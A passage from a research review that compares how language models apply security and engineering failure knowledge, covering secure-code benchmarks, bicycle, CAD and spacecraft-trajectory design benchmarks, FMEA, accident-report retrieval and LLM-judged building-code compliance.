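OpenAI's gap shrank from 30 points with GPT-4o in 2024 to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. DeepSeek's gap shrank by about 9 points, and the gaps of four other Chinese companies shrank by 4 to 6. Google's hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a gap of 28 points.

Google's models made some progress despite the flat line. They wrote working programs 69% of the time at first and 94% of the time later, and the share of all programs that were both working and secure rose by about as many percentage points. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell from about 44% to 30%. In all seven model families, the newest version wrote working, secure programs more often than the first.

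Progress has been unsteady and uneven. Most of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5, whose gap was about 10 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better. The newest leading models from three companies reintroduced a weakness that their predecessors had mostly avoided. For a simple text search, they used a powerful pattern-matching tool that a carefully chosen input can overload, whereas the older models used a less powerful method that compared the text directly.

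Some flaws have hardly changed. A program that records outside text in a log should remove line breaks, because otherwise somebody could forge entries. Nearly every working program from every model family omitted this step. The weakness has its own entry in the CWE list and the fix is usually a single line, so neither obscurity nor difficulty convincingly explains the omission.

The 13-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is also larger than the 8% that Rahman and colleagues measured. They used fewer CWEval tasks, in three languages rather than five, and the uncertainty range around their 8% includes 13%. A strong model asked for a short function probably writes an insecure program about one time in ten.

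Models appear to write less secure code on larger tasks. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) retested thirteen current models and found that security improved with general capability. But on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, leading agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks. These changes can depend on rules elsewhere in the project, and an agent may know a security principle without noticing where it applies.

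The most pessimistic figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites Veracode's latest report, which found that 44% of the code generated by more than 100 models failed the company's security tests, and that the rate had barely changed over four years. This doesn't contradict the progress at OpenAI, because an average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve.

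The results suggest that the gap is closing for short functions and the strongest models, though some exceptions persist. They give much less reason to expect the same for whole projects, where the gap is wide and nobody has tracked it over several generations of models.

### Text or later training

None of this settles where the improvement came from, because successive versions differ in size, data and training methods all at once.

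Differences in knowledge of the rules probably don't explain why some models write more secure code than others. Patir and colleagues turned 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 exam questions. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, scored 95.5% on the rules for web software, and no model in the main comparison scored above 96.5%. Yet GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which scored at most one point higher than Qwen on the exam, wrote secure, working code for 60.5% of the CWEval tasks, compared with 41.2% for Qwen.

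Patir and colleagues also subtract the code scores from the exam scores and report average gaps of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on a benchmark of complete web applications. Both gaps are inflated, because guessing earns about half marks on the many questions with two possible answers, and the code scores count programs that didn't work as failures. Nearly half of the web applications that GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote failed their ordinary tests, which don't check security.

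The models did have one weak spot on the exam. On rules for C and C++, every model in the main comparison did worst on questions about why breaking the rule causes harm, which is what a failure narrative explains. Across a wider set of ten models, those with higher exam scores also wrote more secure code, so better explanations might still help, though stronger models tend to do better on both anyway.

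Further training can change the code a model writes with little change in its knowledge. One version of Qwen2.5-14B was trained further on examples of secure and insecure code. Its exam scores stayed within a point of the original's, but the share of its web applications that were both working and secure rose from 3.8% to 8.4%. It did no better than the original on the shorter CWEval tasks. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning for security, scored 30.3% on CWEval, compared with 41.2% for the original, partly because fewer of its programs worked.

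Reasoning may account for some of OpenAI's improvement. The gap shrank most from GPT-4o, which answered directly, to GPT-5, which reasons first. But reasoning can't explain all of the improvement in this comparison, since the DeepSeek versions also improved and ran without it.

Training on tests might also explain the regression in text searches. If developers reward a model for passing tests of whether a program works, it may learn to choose flexible tools that handle more cases, and it would lose no reward if those tools were vulnerable to overload. This is a guess, and Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether newer models' training favours such tools. They warn that CWEval was public before most of the models came out, so some may have trained on its tasks. That could inflate the improvement, but it wouldn't explain why the log flaw persists.

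Programming tools may shape the code more than either. A program that checks a digital signature on a login token should accept only the method it expects. This rule was broken by 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python programs. The models had access to the same advice about both languages, but the Python library can't read a token unless the programmer names a method. Python examples that omit it don't run, so few of them are likely to remain in tutorials for a model to copy. Python programs did worse on tasks that involved loading data from a common file format, where the tool's default was unsafe. Of the working programs, 80% were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe option that the prompt had imported. In JavaScript, where the usual tool is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure on these tasks.

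For brackets, the equivalent would be a drawing program that refuses to create an inside corner until the designer enters a radius.

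## Mechanical designs tested against physics and stated requirements

Each software task had one test of whether a program worked and another of whether it was secure, so researchers could tell a careless program from a broken one. Tests of physical designs seldom allow this. If a generated bracket cracks, there are three possible causes:

- Missing knowledge: the model never learned that sharp inside corners crack.
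- Unapplied knowledge: the model can explain why they crack but draws one anyway.
- Execution error: the model decides to round the corner, but its script rounds the wrong edge.

Accident reports in the training data could give a model knowledge it lacks, and they might prompt it to apply what it knows, but they would do little to stop it from rounding the wrong edge.

Three tests on the same part could separate the causes. These results are invented:

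| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Explain why a sharp inside corner cracks | 95% |
| Design a bracket, with the minimum corner radius in the request | 90% |
| Design a bracket, with no mention of corners or fatigue | 43% |

The model fails 57% of the time when the request omits the constraint and 10% of the time when the request gives the radius, so execution errors probably account for at most 10 of the 57 percentage points. Based on the exam, missing knowledge accounts for about 5. The other 42 or so are failures to apply knowledge the model has.

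Most benchmarks of mechanical design include the constraints in the request, so success on them is weak evidence that a model learned anything from accident reports or textbooks. Failure can't come from ignorance of the constraints, though the model may not know how to satisfy them.

### Bicycles from a language model, trained generators and optimisers

The most direct comparison between text and design data uses bicycles. *BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) gave the same design problems to a language model, to generative models trained on about 3,000 bicycles from the BIKED dataset, and to optimisers. Each design has 64 values, such as tube lengths and wall thicknesses, and must satisfy 40 constraints. Thirty-two concern geometry (for example, the crank must clear the ground), six concern whether the rider can reach the pedals and handlebars, and two require the frame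 to be strong enough with a safety margin of 1.5. The ten objectives include low weight and low drag. Formulas check most constraints, and trained predictors replace slow simulations of strength.

The language model was OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, which led a general ranking of models in October 2025. Its prompt described all 40 constraints in words and included 25 valid and 25 invalid bicycles with their scores, so GPT-5 had negative data as well. It wrote 100 designs for each of 100 requests. Each request gave a rider's measurements, a use such as commuting, and a short description.

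The table shows the average number of constraints that each design violated. Where a group contains several methods, it gives the range.

| Source of designs | Request known in advance | New request | 26 constraints hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, picked at random | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Dataset, after discarding invalid designs | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45 | 1.29 | not tested |
| Generators trained on designs | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
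| Generators trained on designs and scores | 0.00 | 0.00 to 2.58 | 0.51 to 1.54 |
| Optimisers | 0.00 to 0.09 | not tested | 0.68 to 3.57 |

An average of 0.45 violations per design means that at least 55% of GPT-5's designs satisfied every constraint, since an invalid design violates at least one. Its designs were also mediocre on the objectives. On a quality score that counts only valid designs, GPT-5 got 0.0086, compared with 0.0151 for picking valid bicycles from the dataset and 0.0195 for the best generator.

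The zeros in the first column do not show that design data teaches constraints better than text does. The methods other than GPT-5 could have up to a million designs scored, and the generators trained only on designs used this scoring to discard their invalid ones. GPT-5 had 50 examples and could not test its designs. It also had to write 6,400 numbers per request in the right order, with no other output. In the sample request, the rider's measurements have no units and appear to be in metres, while the bicycle's are in millimetres. Some of GPT-5's violations may therefore be mistakes in carrying out the task.

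In the dataset, 95% of the bicycles fail one of the two strength constraints and 80% fail the other, mainly because BikeCAD's users often kept the default wall thickness. These failures account for about two-thirds of the dataset's average of 2.70 violations per bicycle. GPT-5 mostly did not copy these thin tubes, since a model that failed both constraints as often as the dataset does would average 1.75 violations from those two alone. This is what we would expect if GPT-5 had learned design constraints from text, but the prompt stated both constraints and showed GPT-5 frames that met them, so training on text may have contributed nothing.

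The last column is a better test of inheritance. Regenwetter and colleagues withheld 26 of the geometric constraints from the methods and scored the designs on all 40. They chose constraints that fewer than 5% of the dataset's bicycles violate, so a method could in principle infer them from the examples. Real bicycles that met the other constraints averaged 0.12 violations of the withheld ones. The two generators trained on such bicycles averaged 0.62 and 1.05 violations, five to nine times as many. One optimiser, which had violated nothing when given every constraint, now averaged 3.57, more than a bicycle picked at random. This is expected from the penalty formula when a constraint is missing from the list.

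GPT-5 has no result in that column because Regenwetter and colleagues left it out, citing time and cost, although one run on the benchmark took about an hour and cost about $40. The missing test would involve deleting the 26 descriptions from the prompt and counting how many of those constraints the designs still met. Until somebody does this with a current model, the comparison supports only the conclusion that, in late 2025, a leading language model that had been given the constraints broke them more often than most methods that could test their designs.

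### Errors on stated constraints in nine fields

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label the errors in failed designs to look for explanations, which a count of violations does not provide. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks from nine fields, including structures, mechanical systems, robotics and electronic circuits. The tasks have 473 requirements in total, and many different designs can meet the requirements of a task. A program extracts the design from the model's answer, simulates it and grades it against those requirements.

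The requests state the constraints. Before accepting a task into the benchmark, Guo and colleagues used a language model to check whether the description contained enough information to solve it. If the model flagged missing information, they worked with the task's author to add it. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes the gaps that would test whether a model applies inherited constraints.

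OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, at 34%, while GPT-4o passed 16% of the time. The best result on the 13 structural tasks was 50%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on the seven mechanical tasks it was 29%, from o3 at a high reasoning setting. Every model failed all the tasks on analogue circuits. These models are now out of date, so the scores are less useful than the errors the models made.

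The annotators could give a failed design several labels. The published percentages fit totals of 111 labels for o4-mini, 113 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 114 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which give these counts:

| Error | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked engineering knowledge | 37 (33%) | 36 (32%) | 35 (31%) |
| Violated a stated constraint | 28 (25%) | 36 (32%) | 41 (36%) |
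| Reused a memorised solution without adapting it | 21 (19%) | 18 (16%) | 12 (11%) |
| Invented an equation, value or design | 14 (13%) | 14 (12%) | 15 (13%) |
| Calculated wrongly | 10 (9%) | 7 (6%) | 8 (7%) |
| Other | 1 (1%) | 2 (2%) | 3 (3%) |

About a third of the labels are for missing knowledge, which supports the idea that better text could help. The memorised solutions are evidence of the opposite problem. A textbook circuit or controller is chosen because it works under the textbook's conditions. A model that reproduces it for a different load or voltage has learned the design without the conditions that made it acceptable. More worked examples could strengthen this habit unless they also explain when the solution fails.

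A model could violate a stated constraint for any of several reasons. It might fail to retain a budget limit from a long prompt, or retain the limit but lack the knowledge to meet it. Calculation errors were relatively rare, but this category covers only wrong arithmetic within a correct method, so it leaves out other failures of execution.

Guo and colleagues ran every task three times. Of the tasks that o3 solved at least once, it solved 61% all three times. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for its failures on the other 39%, because it produced a passing design for each of those tasks at least once. When the team showed o3 its earlier designs and their test results, its pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. This rise does not show whether o3 had lacked knowledge or had failed to apply it, because feedback can both teach a model something new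 and catch its slips.

### Parts that fit together

Execution has improved quickly. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on writing scripts that build objects such as chairs, tables and card holders, most of them from several parts. Each model had one attempt at each of 106 designs. The constraints stated in each request were the parts, which parts connect, the type of each connection (an interlocking joint, for example), the allowed clearances (the gaps that let one part slide into another), the material and the manufacturing method.

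GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 57.55% of the designs, or 61 of 106. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, passed on 1.89%, or two. GPT-5.5 came between them:

| Check | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script runs and exports a model | 37% | 77% | 99% |
| Geometry is valid | 13% | 66% | 90% |
| Correct parts | 18% | 69% | 90% |
| Correct parts connected | 5% | 59% | 86% |
| Correct type of connection | 1% | 49% | 74% |
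| Passes every check | 2% | 35% | 58% |

The three rows on parts and connections give scores that fall when a model leaves something out or adds something wrong. A script that doesn't run gets zero on every later check, which lowers GPT-4o's figures throughout. But its geometry was also poor when the script did run. Of the 39 objects it exported, 25 had parts that overlapped, although each part was sound by itself. GPT-6 Astra almost never made this mistake. Its geometric errors were mostly parts whose own surfaces crossed, in 10 of 105 objects. Its weakest results were for the type of connection. For example, it might make two parts touch without the joint the request called for.

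Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead could come from the set-up, since Dong and colleagues ran it through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the other models through a general service. However, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o is also large, and both used the general service.

Even the leading models still have difficulty making parts fit together. Where the team could measure a clearance, GPT-6 Astra's differed from the reference by 0.33 mm on average and GPT-5.5's by 0.48 mm. The benchmark's reference table lists a precision of 0.05 to 0.10 mm for computer-controlled milling, so errors of this size could make a joint loose or impossible to assemble. The averages leave out connections that a model failed to make, so they can't be used to rank the models. One weak model had an average error of only 0.20 mm, probably because it made only the simplest joints.

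Dong and colleagues had a model judge function and stability from engineering drawings, without simulating any loads, so the 57.55% figure is not the share of chairs that would hold a person. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 20 designs, but a drawing that looks sturdy can hide a weak joint, as with the hanger rods at the Hyatt Regency. Nobody has built the reference designs either.

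The improvement matters to the question of inherited constraints mainly because it allows a better experiment. When GPT-4o produced a bad chair, it was hard to tell whether the model had failed to account for the load or had only failed to attach the legs. With a model that nearly always produces valid geometry, researchers could leave a requirement out of the request and have a reasonable chance of learning whether the designs meet it anyway.

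### Asteroid missions with sound plans and invalid trajectories

The clearest separation of knowledge from execution comes from orbital mechanics. The Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition gives teams of experts about four weeks to solve a spacecraft navigation problem. In the 2023 edition, a fleet of ships had 15 years to leave mining equipment on asteroids chosen from 60,000 candidates, come back later for the material and bring it to Earth. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to language model agents that could write and run programs and use the official checker.

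The prompt contained the full rules. For example, a ship had to stay at least 0.3 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and on reaching an asteroid it had to match the asteroid's position to within 1,000 km and its speed to within 1 m/s. No attempt produced a solution that the checker accepted.

The models' plans were much better than their results. Experts who had competed in that edition wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for a good strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to grade about 100 plans from each model. The average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo (2023) to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The better plans scheduled equipment delivery early and material collection late, and used quick estimates to rule out asteroids that were too hard to reach.

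These scores are approximate. The average for a small sample of GPT-5's plans ranged from 10.75 to 19.75, depending on which of four models graded them. The models' plans also had gaps in coordinating the whole fleet, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 58.5% of the criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 34%. Del Campo and colleagues conclude that models typically do not fail because of poor strategy, but this is too generous for fleet coordination.

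The team studied more than 600 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct its own programs, looking for errors in execution. The most serious and widespread error was mixing kilometres with metres, days with seconds, or one coordinate system with another. In one typical case, a program passed a distance in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) to a routine that expected kilometres, and the routine found no trajectory. The model misdiagnosed the failure as too narrow a launch window and searched a wider one instead of checking the numbers. A more trivial error was a blank line at the end of the solution file, which crashed the checker. The model often put the line back even after repeated error messages.

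Unit errors show how closely mistakes in execution can be related to failures to apply knowledge. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied data in imperial units and another read them as metric. Engineering courses have retold the story ever since, so a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost certainly trained on it many times and could explain the lesson, but its programs still mixed up units. Del Campo and colleagues found that adding explicit warnings about common errors to the prompt was very useful. This suggests that the problem was partly a lack of cues, as it was for programs that became more secure when the prompt named a weakness.

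The detailed study of errors covers a single model from early 2025, and agents have since become more capable. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (November 2026) describes an agent working on a part with more than a thousand adjustable dimensions. In one run, the agent wrote 16 programs and submitted designs for simulation in six rounds, with a limit of 14 simulations. Before each simulation, the design had to pass an automatic check and the agent had to predict the results, which gives an agent a chance to notice that its numbers make no sense.

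### Constraints that the request leaves out

Few studies of mechanical design have tested unstated constraints, and most of those use questions instead of design tasks. An early example is DesignQA, based on the 2024 rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students build racing cars. Its 1,451 questions test whether a model can find rules, identify parts in pictures and decide whether a design complies. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025), a summary from Autodesk Research, which helped develop the benchmark, reports that models retrieved explicit rules reasonably well. They did worse when a question required them to combine several rules or involved an implicit constraint. Models might miss more in less orderly text, since a rulebook states constraints about as clearly as writing can. But these results come from older models, and DesignQA tests reading rather than design.

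Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, came closer to testing the conditions that engineers take for granted. They asked four models 20 questions about the purpose behind a design, repeated each question, and counted only the worst answer. GPT-4o scored 0.88 out of 1 for explaining why a design was arranged as it was, but only 0.38 for rejecting absurd suggestions, such as a motor far too powerful for its job. Two of the other three models scored 0.25 on absurd suggestions. Each category had only a few questions, so one answer could change a score considerably. Still, the models seemed more ready to justify a design than to object to it, which matters because a model that designs has to reject some of its own first ideas.

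Material selection provides evidence of how models handle incomplete design requests. Grandi describes another benchmark, MSEval, which compares models' choices with more than 10,000 survey responses from design professionals. The models usually suggested materials that would work, but they strongly favoured titanium, composites and other high-performance materials, even for products that had to be cheap or mass-produced. Reporting bias may be one reason, since people have more to write about a titanium bracket than about a mild steel one.

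*Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) found a similar tendency in the strength of parts. Its agents revised their designs after simulations until the safety factor, the ratio of a part's strength to its load, was between 2 and 5. Every model's approved designs had safety factors close to 5. The agents also reduced the amount of material as they revised, so they had probably started with parts that were stronger than necessary and stopped soon after reaching the allowed range.

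If this pattern holds more widely, language models and design databases err in opposite directions. BIKED's frames tend to be too thin, while language models may make parts too strong and too expensive because accounts of failures describe parts that broke, and people rarely investigate parts for being much heavier than necessary. A model trained on text could then learn general caution from accident reports without learning the particular constraints. For now this is a guess based on two benchmarks, neither of which tested where the caution came from.

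In *ExpConCAD* (2026), "implicit" has a simpler meaning. The descriptions convey an object's appearance but leave out many of the spatial relations between its parts. To complete one, a model has to work out, for example, that a lid must be as wide as its box. It doesn't need to know how lids fail, so a good score would be evidence of spatial reasoning, not of lessons learned from accidents.

Unstated constraints are hard to test partly because a benchmark's developers have to know them. Developers often start from existing design files, which have the same gaps as other data drawn only from surviving designs. *CADEngBench* (2026) notes that its source files sometimes lack materials, tolerances, operating conditions and the designer's intentions. It therefore checks measurable requirements and does not certify that the part can be manufactured.

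In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026), a language model writes out the physical relationships, compatibility rules and objectives for a robot before any design exists. Engineers can inspect and correct these assumptions, and an optimiser then searches for the best designs under them. Reasonable people could choose different assumptions, and the choice can change which designs appear feasible. The method turns knowledge that a model might not apply into constraints that the optimiser must obey, but its guarantees cover only the assumptions that were written down.

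Researchers could adapt an existing benchmark to test unstated constraints directly. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) provides 50 design briefs with explicit requirements, drawn from sources such as patents, engineering standards and student competitions, and checks the designs by simulating their stresses. One brief is for a vehicle frame that must survive impacts and a rollover, with a load factor of at least 1.5 against buckling, the sudden bending of a thin tube under compression. Researchers could delete the words about buckling and keep the simulation. They would also have to lower the pass mark to 1, the load factor at which the frame buckles, because no model could be expected to guess 1.5. If a model's frames passed with the full brief but buckled with the shortened one, the failures could not be due to an inability to design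 a frame that resists buckling. A written question would then show whether the model could state that thin tubes can buckle under compression.

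## Review, retrieval and external checks

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people could build in a garage. In the story, the design works and he shares the plans online, but the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. He would have learned this if he had asked the model, but he didn't think to ask, and he cannot take the plans back.

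The model in this story can describe the danger, but its design doesn't account for it. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He compares an ordinary table saw, whose operator has to be careful every time, with one that stops when it touches skin, whose designers have to solve the problem only once. If each of 1,000 users had a 1% chance of forgetting to ask about misuse, at least one would almost certainly forget.

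Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that a human inventor working without AI could make the same mistake. He suggested ordinary remedies, such as structured interviews, training inventors to brainstorm unforeseen consequences, and red teams that look for problems. He expected these to reduce the risk without removing it, and pointed out that an AI would overlook things too. Wentworth agreed that the story didn't depend on AI, but thought a system's ability to notice subtle problems should grow along with its ability to design.

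Byrnes's remedy could be easy to apply with a language model, because software can add a question about unforeseen consequences to every design request, so nobody has to remember to ask. But the remedy works only if the model knows about the danger, the question prompts it to mention that danger, and somebody acts on the answer.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay gave a reason to doubt that a model would mention the bomb. Suppose 99% of the people who invented such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet. All the published plans would then come from the other 1%, and a model that imitates published plans would write as those people did.

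Asking for a review is one of four ways to bring failure knowledge into a design when the prior does not supply it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A design and a question about failures | A list of possible failures | The question is too general, or nobody acts on the answer |
| Retrieval | A search, and a collection of reports or regulations | Relevant passages | Nobody wrote the passage, or the search misses it |
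| Explicit model | Requirements and data about parts | Equations that a design must satisfy | An equation is missing or wrong |
| External check | A finished design | A measurement or a verdict | The test doesn't cover the constraint |

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers already have a routine for asking what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a product part by part and lists the ways each part could fail, with the causes and effects. The method began in the aerospace and defence industries in the 1950s and 1960s, and car industry standards now require it. Many teams rate each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings:

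risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

For a shelf bracket, a crack at the inside corner might score 7 × 6 × 8 = 336, with a high detection rating because the shelf hides the corner. A loose decorative cap might score 2 × 6 × 2 = 24. The team would deal with the crack first.

A language model can draft the list of possible failures for engineers to check. In *AI-driven FMEA*, El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this using earlier FMEA reports, product histories, complaints and customer reviews. They compared GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash with expert analysis and with their own earlier trial of GPT-3.5, all now old models. They report that the models made the analysis faster, more accurate and more reliable than traditional methods. They still have people validate the results, and say that full automation would need further testing.

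Text is probably a better guide to the severity of a failure than to its frequency. An accident report on a cracked shelf bracket describes the injury it caused, but seldom gives the number of similar brackets that held. Reporting bias would also mislead a model that judged frequency by how often people write about a failure. The complaints a company receives and its repair records are more useful for estimating frequency, especially if the company also knows how many units it sold.

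FMEA also offers a test of Byrnes's reply. A routine question about how each part could fail would probably catch the bracket's sharp corner, because it brings fatigue to mind. It might well miss the bomb, since a generator that somebody turns into a weapon still generates power. The team would need a separate question about misuse. Similarly, in the experiments on self-review of code, naming a weakness helped models more than a general request for security. So Byrnes is right that a routine can replace a user's memory, but somebody still has to choose questions that cover the danger, which is Wentworth's point about designers.

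### Extracting human errors from accident reports

A review relies on what the model learned in training. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a designer or a model.

Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, used retrieval to help designers at NASA consider human error early. Their small language models, which don't write answers, convert text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Software used these numbers to group accident records into topics. Experts discarded the irrelevant topics, merged similar ones and wrote search questions about the rest, such as what leads train drivers to ignore warnings. They then read the top five results for each search, and sometimes the full reports.

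| Stage | Aviation | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Usable records | 3,826 | 2,979 |
| Topics from the software | 260 | 208 |
| Topics that experts kept | 83 | 42 |
| Themes after merging | 25 | 20 |
| Human errors in the final list | 14 | 9 |

The output links each error to conditions that can produce it. For example, poor shift design can cause fatigue, which can combine with a poor workspace or weak regulations to make a train driver brake late. Designers can use such a chain to write requirements for shifts and cabs before they have a detailed design.

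Irshad and Walsh report no accuracy rate. To measure one, other experts would have to read all the records and compile a second list, which would show the errors the process missed or misread. The score would also depend partly on how well the original experts interpreted the software's output. In ASME's *Lessons from the Past* (2026), an interview about a later journal version of the work, Irshad describes the method as an exploratory tool that complements analysts and does not replace them. His team has used the method's findings in a hazard assessment for a hurricane-relief drone.

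Even without an accuracy rate, some losses are clear. Of 6,501 aviation records, 2,675 (41%) had no text in the probable cause field and were excluded at the start. The remaining records often didn't explain why a pilot made a mistake, so the experts relied more on general knowledge than on the records when they inferred high stress from a sudden emergency, or high workload from an accident during takeoff or landing.

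The software also required at least three records for a topic. That minimum is sensible for finding common errors, but a unique failure like the Hyatt walkway collapse would not get its own topic.

The comparison between industries somewhat supports the idea that lessons transfer. The final lists contain 20 distinct errors, three of which appeared in both industries. Irshad and Walsh judged another seven relevant to the industry that did not report them, making ten out of 20. But the lessons had to be translated first, as when poor railway signalling became poor information from air traffic control. If a search simply returned railway reports to an aircraft designer, the designer would have to do that translation.

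### Retrieving and checking regulations

A regulation is easier to apply than an accident report, because it often gives a number. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models turn building-code clauses into short programs that run inside Revit, a building design tool, and list violations such as rooms with the wrong dimensions. They tried the system on a house and an office building.

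Such systems have well-known problems. Clauses can be ambiguous or refer to other clauses, and building models often lack data. A program cannot check a door's fire rating if nobody recorded it. If the same language model designs the building and writes the checking program, one misreading of a clause could produce both a bad design and a test that passes it. Somebody else would have to verify the program to make this an external check.

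Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, combined retrieval with physics simulation. A language model chose the dimensions of beams, trusses and frames. A simulation then calculated how far each structure would bend and how much stress it would carry, and a fixed program compared the results with code limits. When a design broke a limit, the model received the limit, the calculated value, the difference between them and the direction in which to change the design.

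Across 44 cases, these repairs and a second round of improvements raised compliance from 56.8% to 98.6%. Three versions without the feedback, including one that divided the work among several agents, all scored 56.8%. Luo and colleagues built the test set to include many cases that began with undersized parts, so the 56.8% does not reflect the model's prior alone. In the roughly six of 440 runs that still broke a limit, the structure was a frame whose layout needed to change, but the system could only adjust its dimensions. It reported those designs as failures.

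Removing the retrieval of code clauses left compliance at 100% on nine cases. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because retrieval couldn't have improved a perfect score and the system looked up clauses only after a check had failed. By then, the feedback might already have included the fact that a beam bent 21% too far and needed a deeper section. The clause number let an engineer trace the decision, but it wasn't necessary for the repair. Retrieving clauses before the first draft would better test whether they can fill gaps in the model's prior.

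### Constraints as an explicit model

The robot-design method of Wilhelm and colleagues turns a language model's knowledge into equations that an optimiser must obey when it picks parts from catalogues. For a small robot that follows a line on the floor, one constraint is

target speed ≤ π × wheel diameter × motor revolutions per second

An engineer reading this can see that it leaves out friction and can add it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the first drafts of the models, and a designer corrected them and added measurements. The final model had 61 constraints for the line-following robot and 34 for the four-rotor drone.

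Wilhelm and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-5.5 to choose the parts directly. Of 30 such designs, 23 broke at least one constraint. The team could not fully check the other seven because the catalogues lacked some of the necessary data.

GPT-5.5 seems to have failed to apply constraints it could state, but the comparison does not rule out other causes. When choosing parts directly, it had the requirements and the catalogues but not the finished equations or the optimiser. Some of those equations contained assumptions it had no way of knowing, such as the drone model's rule that only 80% of the battery's listed energy is usable. Meeting dozens of linked constraints also takes a lot of calculation, so some failures were probably calculation errors.

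The explicit model can be wrong too. An expert independently wrote another model for the line-following robot. Only 7 of the 34 best designs from the language model's version satisfied the expert's constraints, while 29 of the expert's 69 best designs satisfied the language model's. They disagreed most over battery life, where the language model's version was more conservative because it allowed for losses. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that neither model is a reliable standard for judging designs.

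The drafts also changed a good deal. The first version with all three objectives (cost, speed and payload) produced 43 designs that were optimal by its own equations, but 19 of them broke a constraint in the final version. The optimiser had solved the early draft as written, so it could not account for what the draft omitted. Writing out the constraints lets an engineer check for omissions but doesn't guarantee that the engineer will find them.

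### A language model in place of the physics verdict

To check a design against an upper limit, an engineer needs two numbers, which give the margin:

margin = (limit − demand) / limit

A design violates a constraint when its margin is negative, meaning the demand exceeds the limit. Regulations supply the limit, such as how far one floor may shift relative to the next. In this example, the demand is how far the building's floors would shift in an earthquake. For a new design, no document gives that number, so someone has to calculate it.

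*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model gives the verdict without that calculation. Its benchmark, VB-Bench, contains 3,577 buildings under six families of building codes (Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian and New Zealand). 2,010 were reconstructed from published descriptions, 832 are synthetic, 658 are based on real buildings and 77 are towers with complex shapes.

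The PE-Loop design system divides the work between a language model and fixed programs. The language model first chooses a structural system, such as a frame with a stiff central core. A fixed search then looks for the narrowest column that works, out of 45 possible widths, and a physics engine calculates the margins for each width tried. If even the widest column fails, the language model picks one change from a short menu, such as adding a core or a wall, and the search starts again. The system allows up to three such changes and 15 runs of the physics engine.

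In the main ablation, a test that changes one component, the team replaced the physics engine's verdict with a language model's. They ran each version three times on 60 buildings, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to propose changes. The published percentages imply these counts out of 180 attempts:

| Who accepts the design | Accepted | Accepted and compliant | Accepted but noncompliant |
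|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| The same language model | 89 | 37 | 52 (58.43%) |
| A stronger language model | 72 | 31 | 41 (56.94%) |

The zero in the top row follows from the method, because the same engine made the final check. The 58.43% means that 52 of the 89 designs the language model accepted broke at least one limit. That rate doesn't describe all 3,577 buildings. The 60 buildings were also unusually hard, since they accounted for 33 of PE-Loop's 34 failures in a larger run on 130 buildings with the same model. On easier buildings, more of the accepted designs would probably have been compliant.

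The language model judging the designs was given the request, the code limits and the dimensions, but no simulation results, so it had to guess the structural demand. An engineer who judged a tower's sway from a list of column sizes might also do badly. The result is strong evidence that knowing a regulation is not enough to verify a building, but we can't infer much from it about whether the model had learned the regulation from text. The ablation didn't include a judge that could write and run its own structural analysis, and such a judge might do much better.

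The judge's mistakes also affected later designs. When the judge wrongly reported a violation, the system tried to repair something that was already adequate. Misdirected repairs used about 44% of the evaluations.

#### How much the language model controlled

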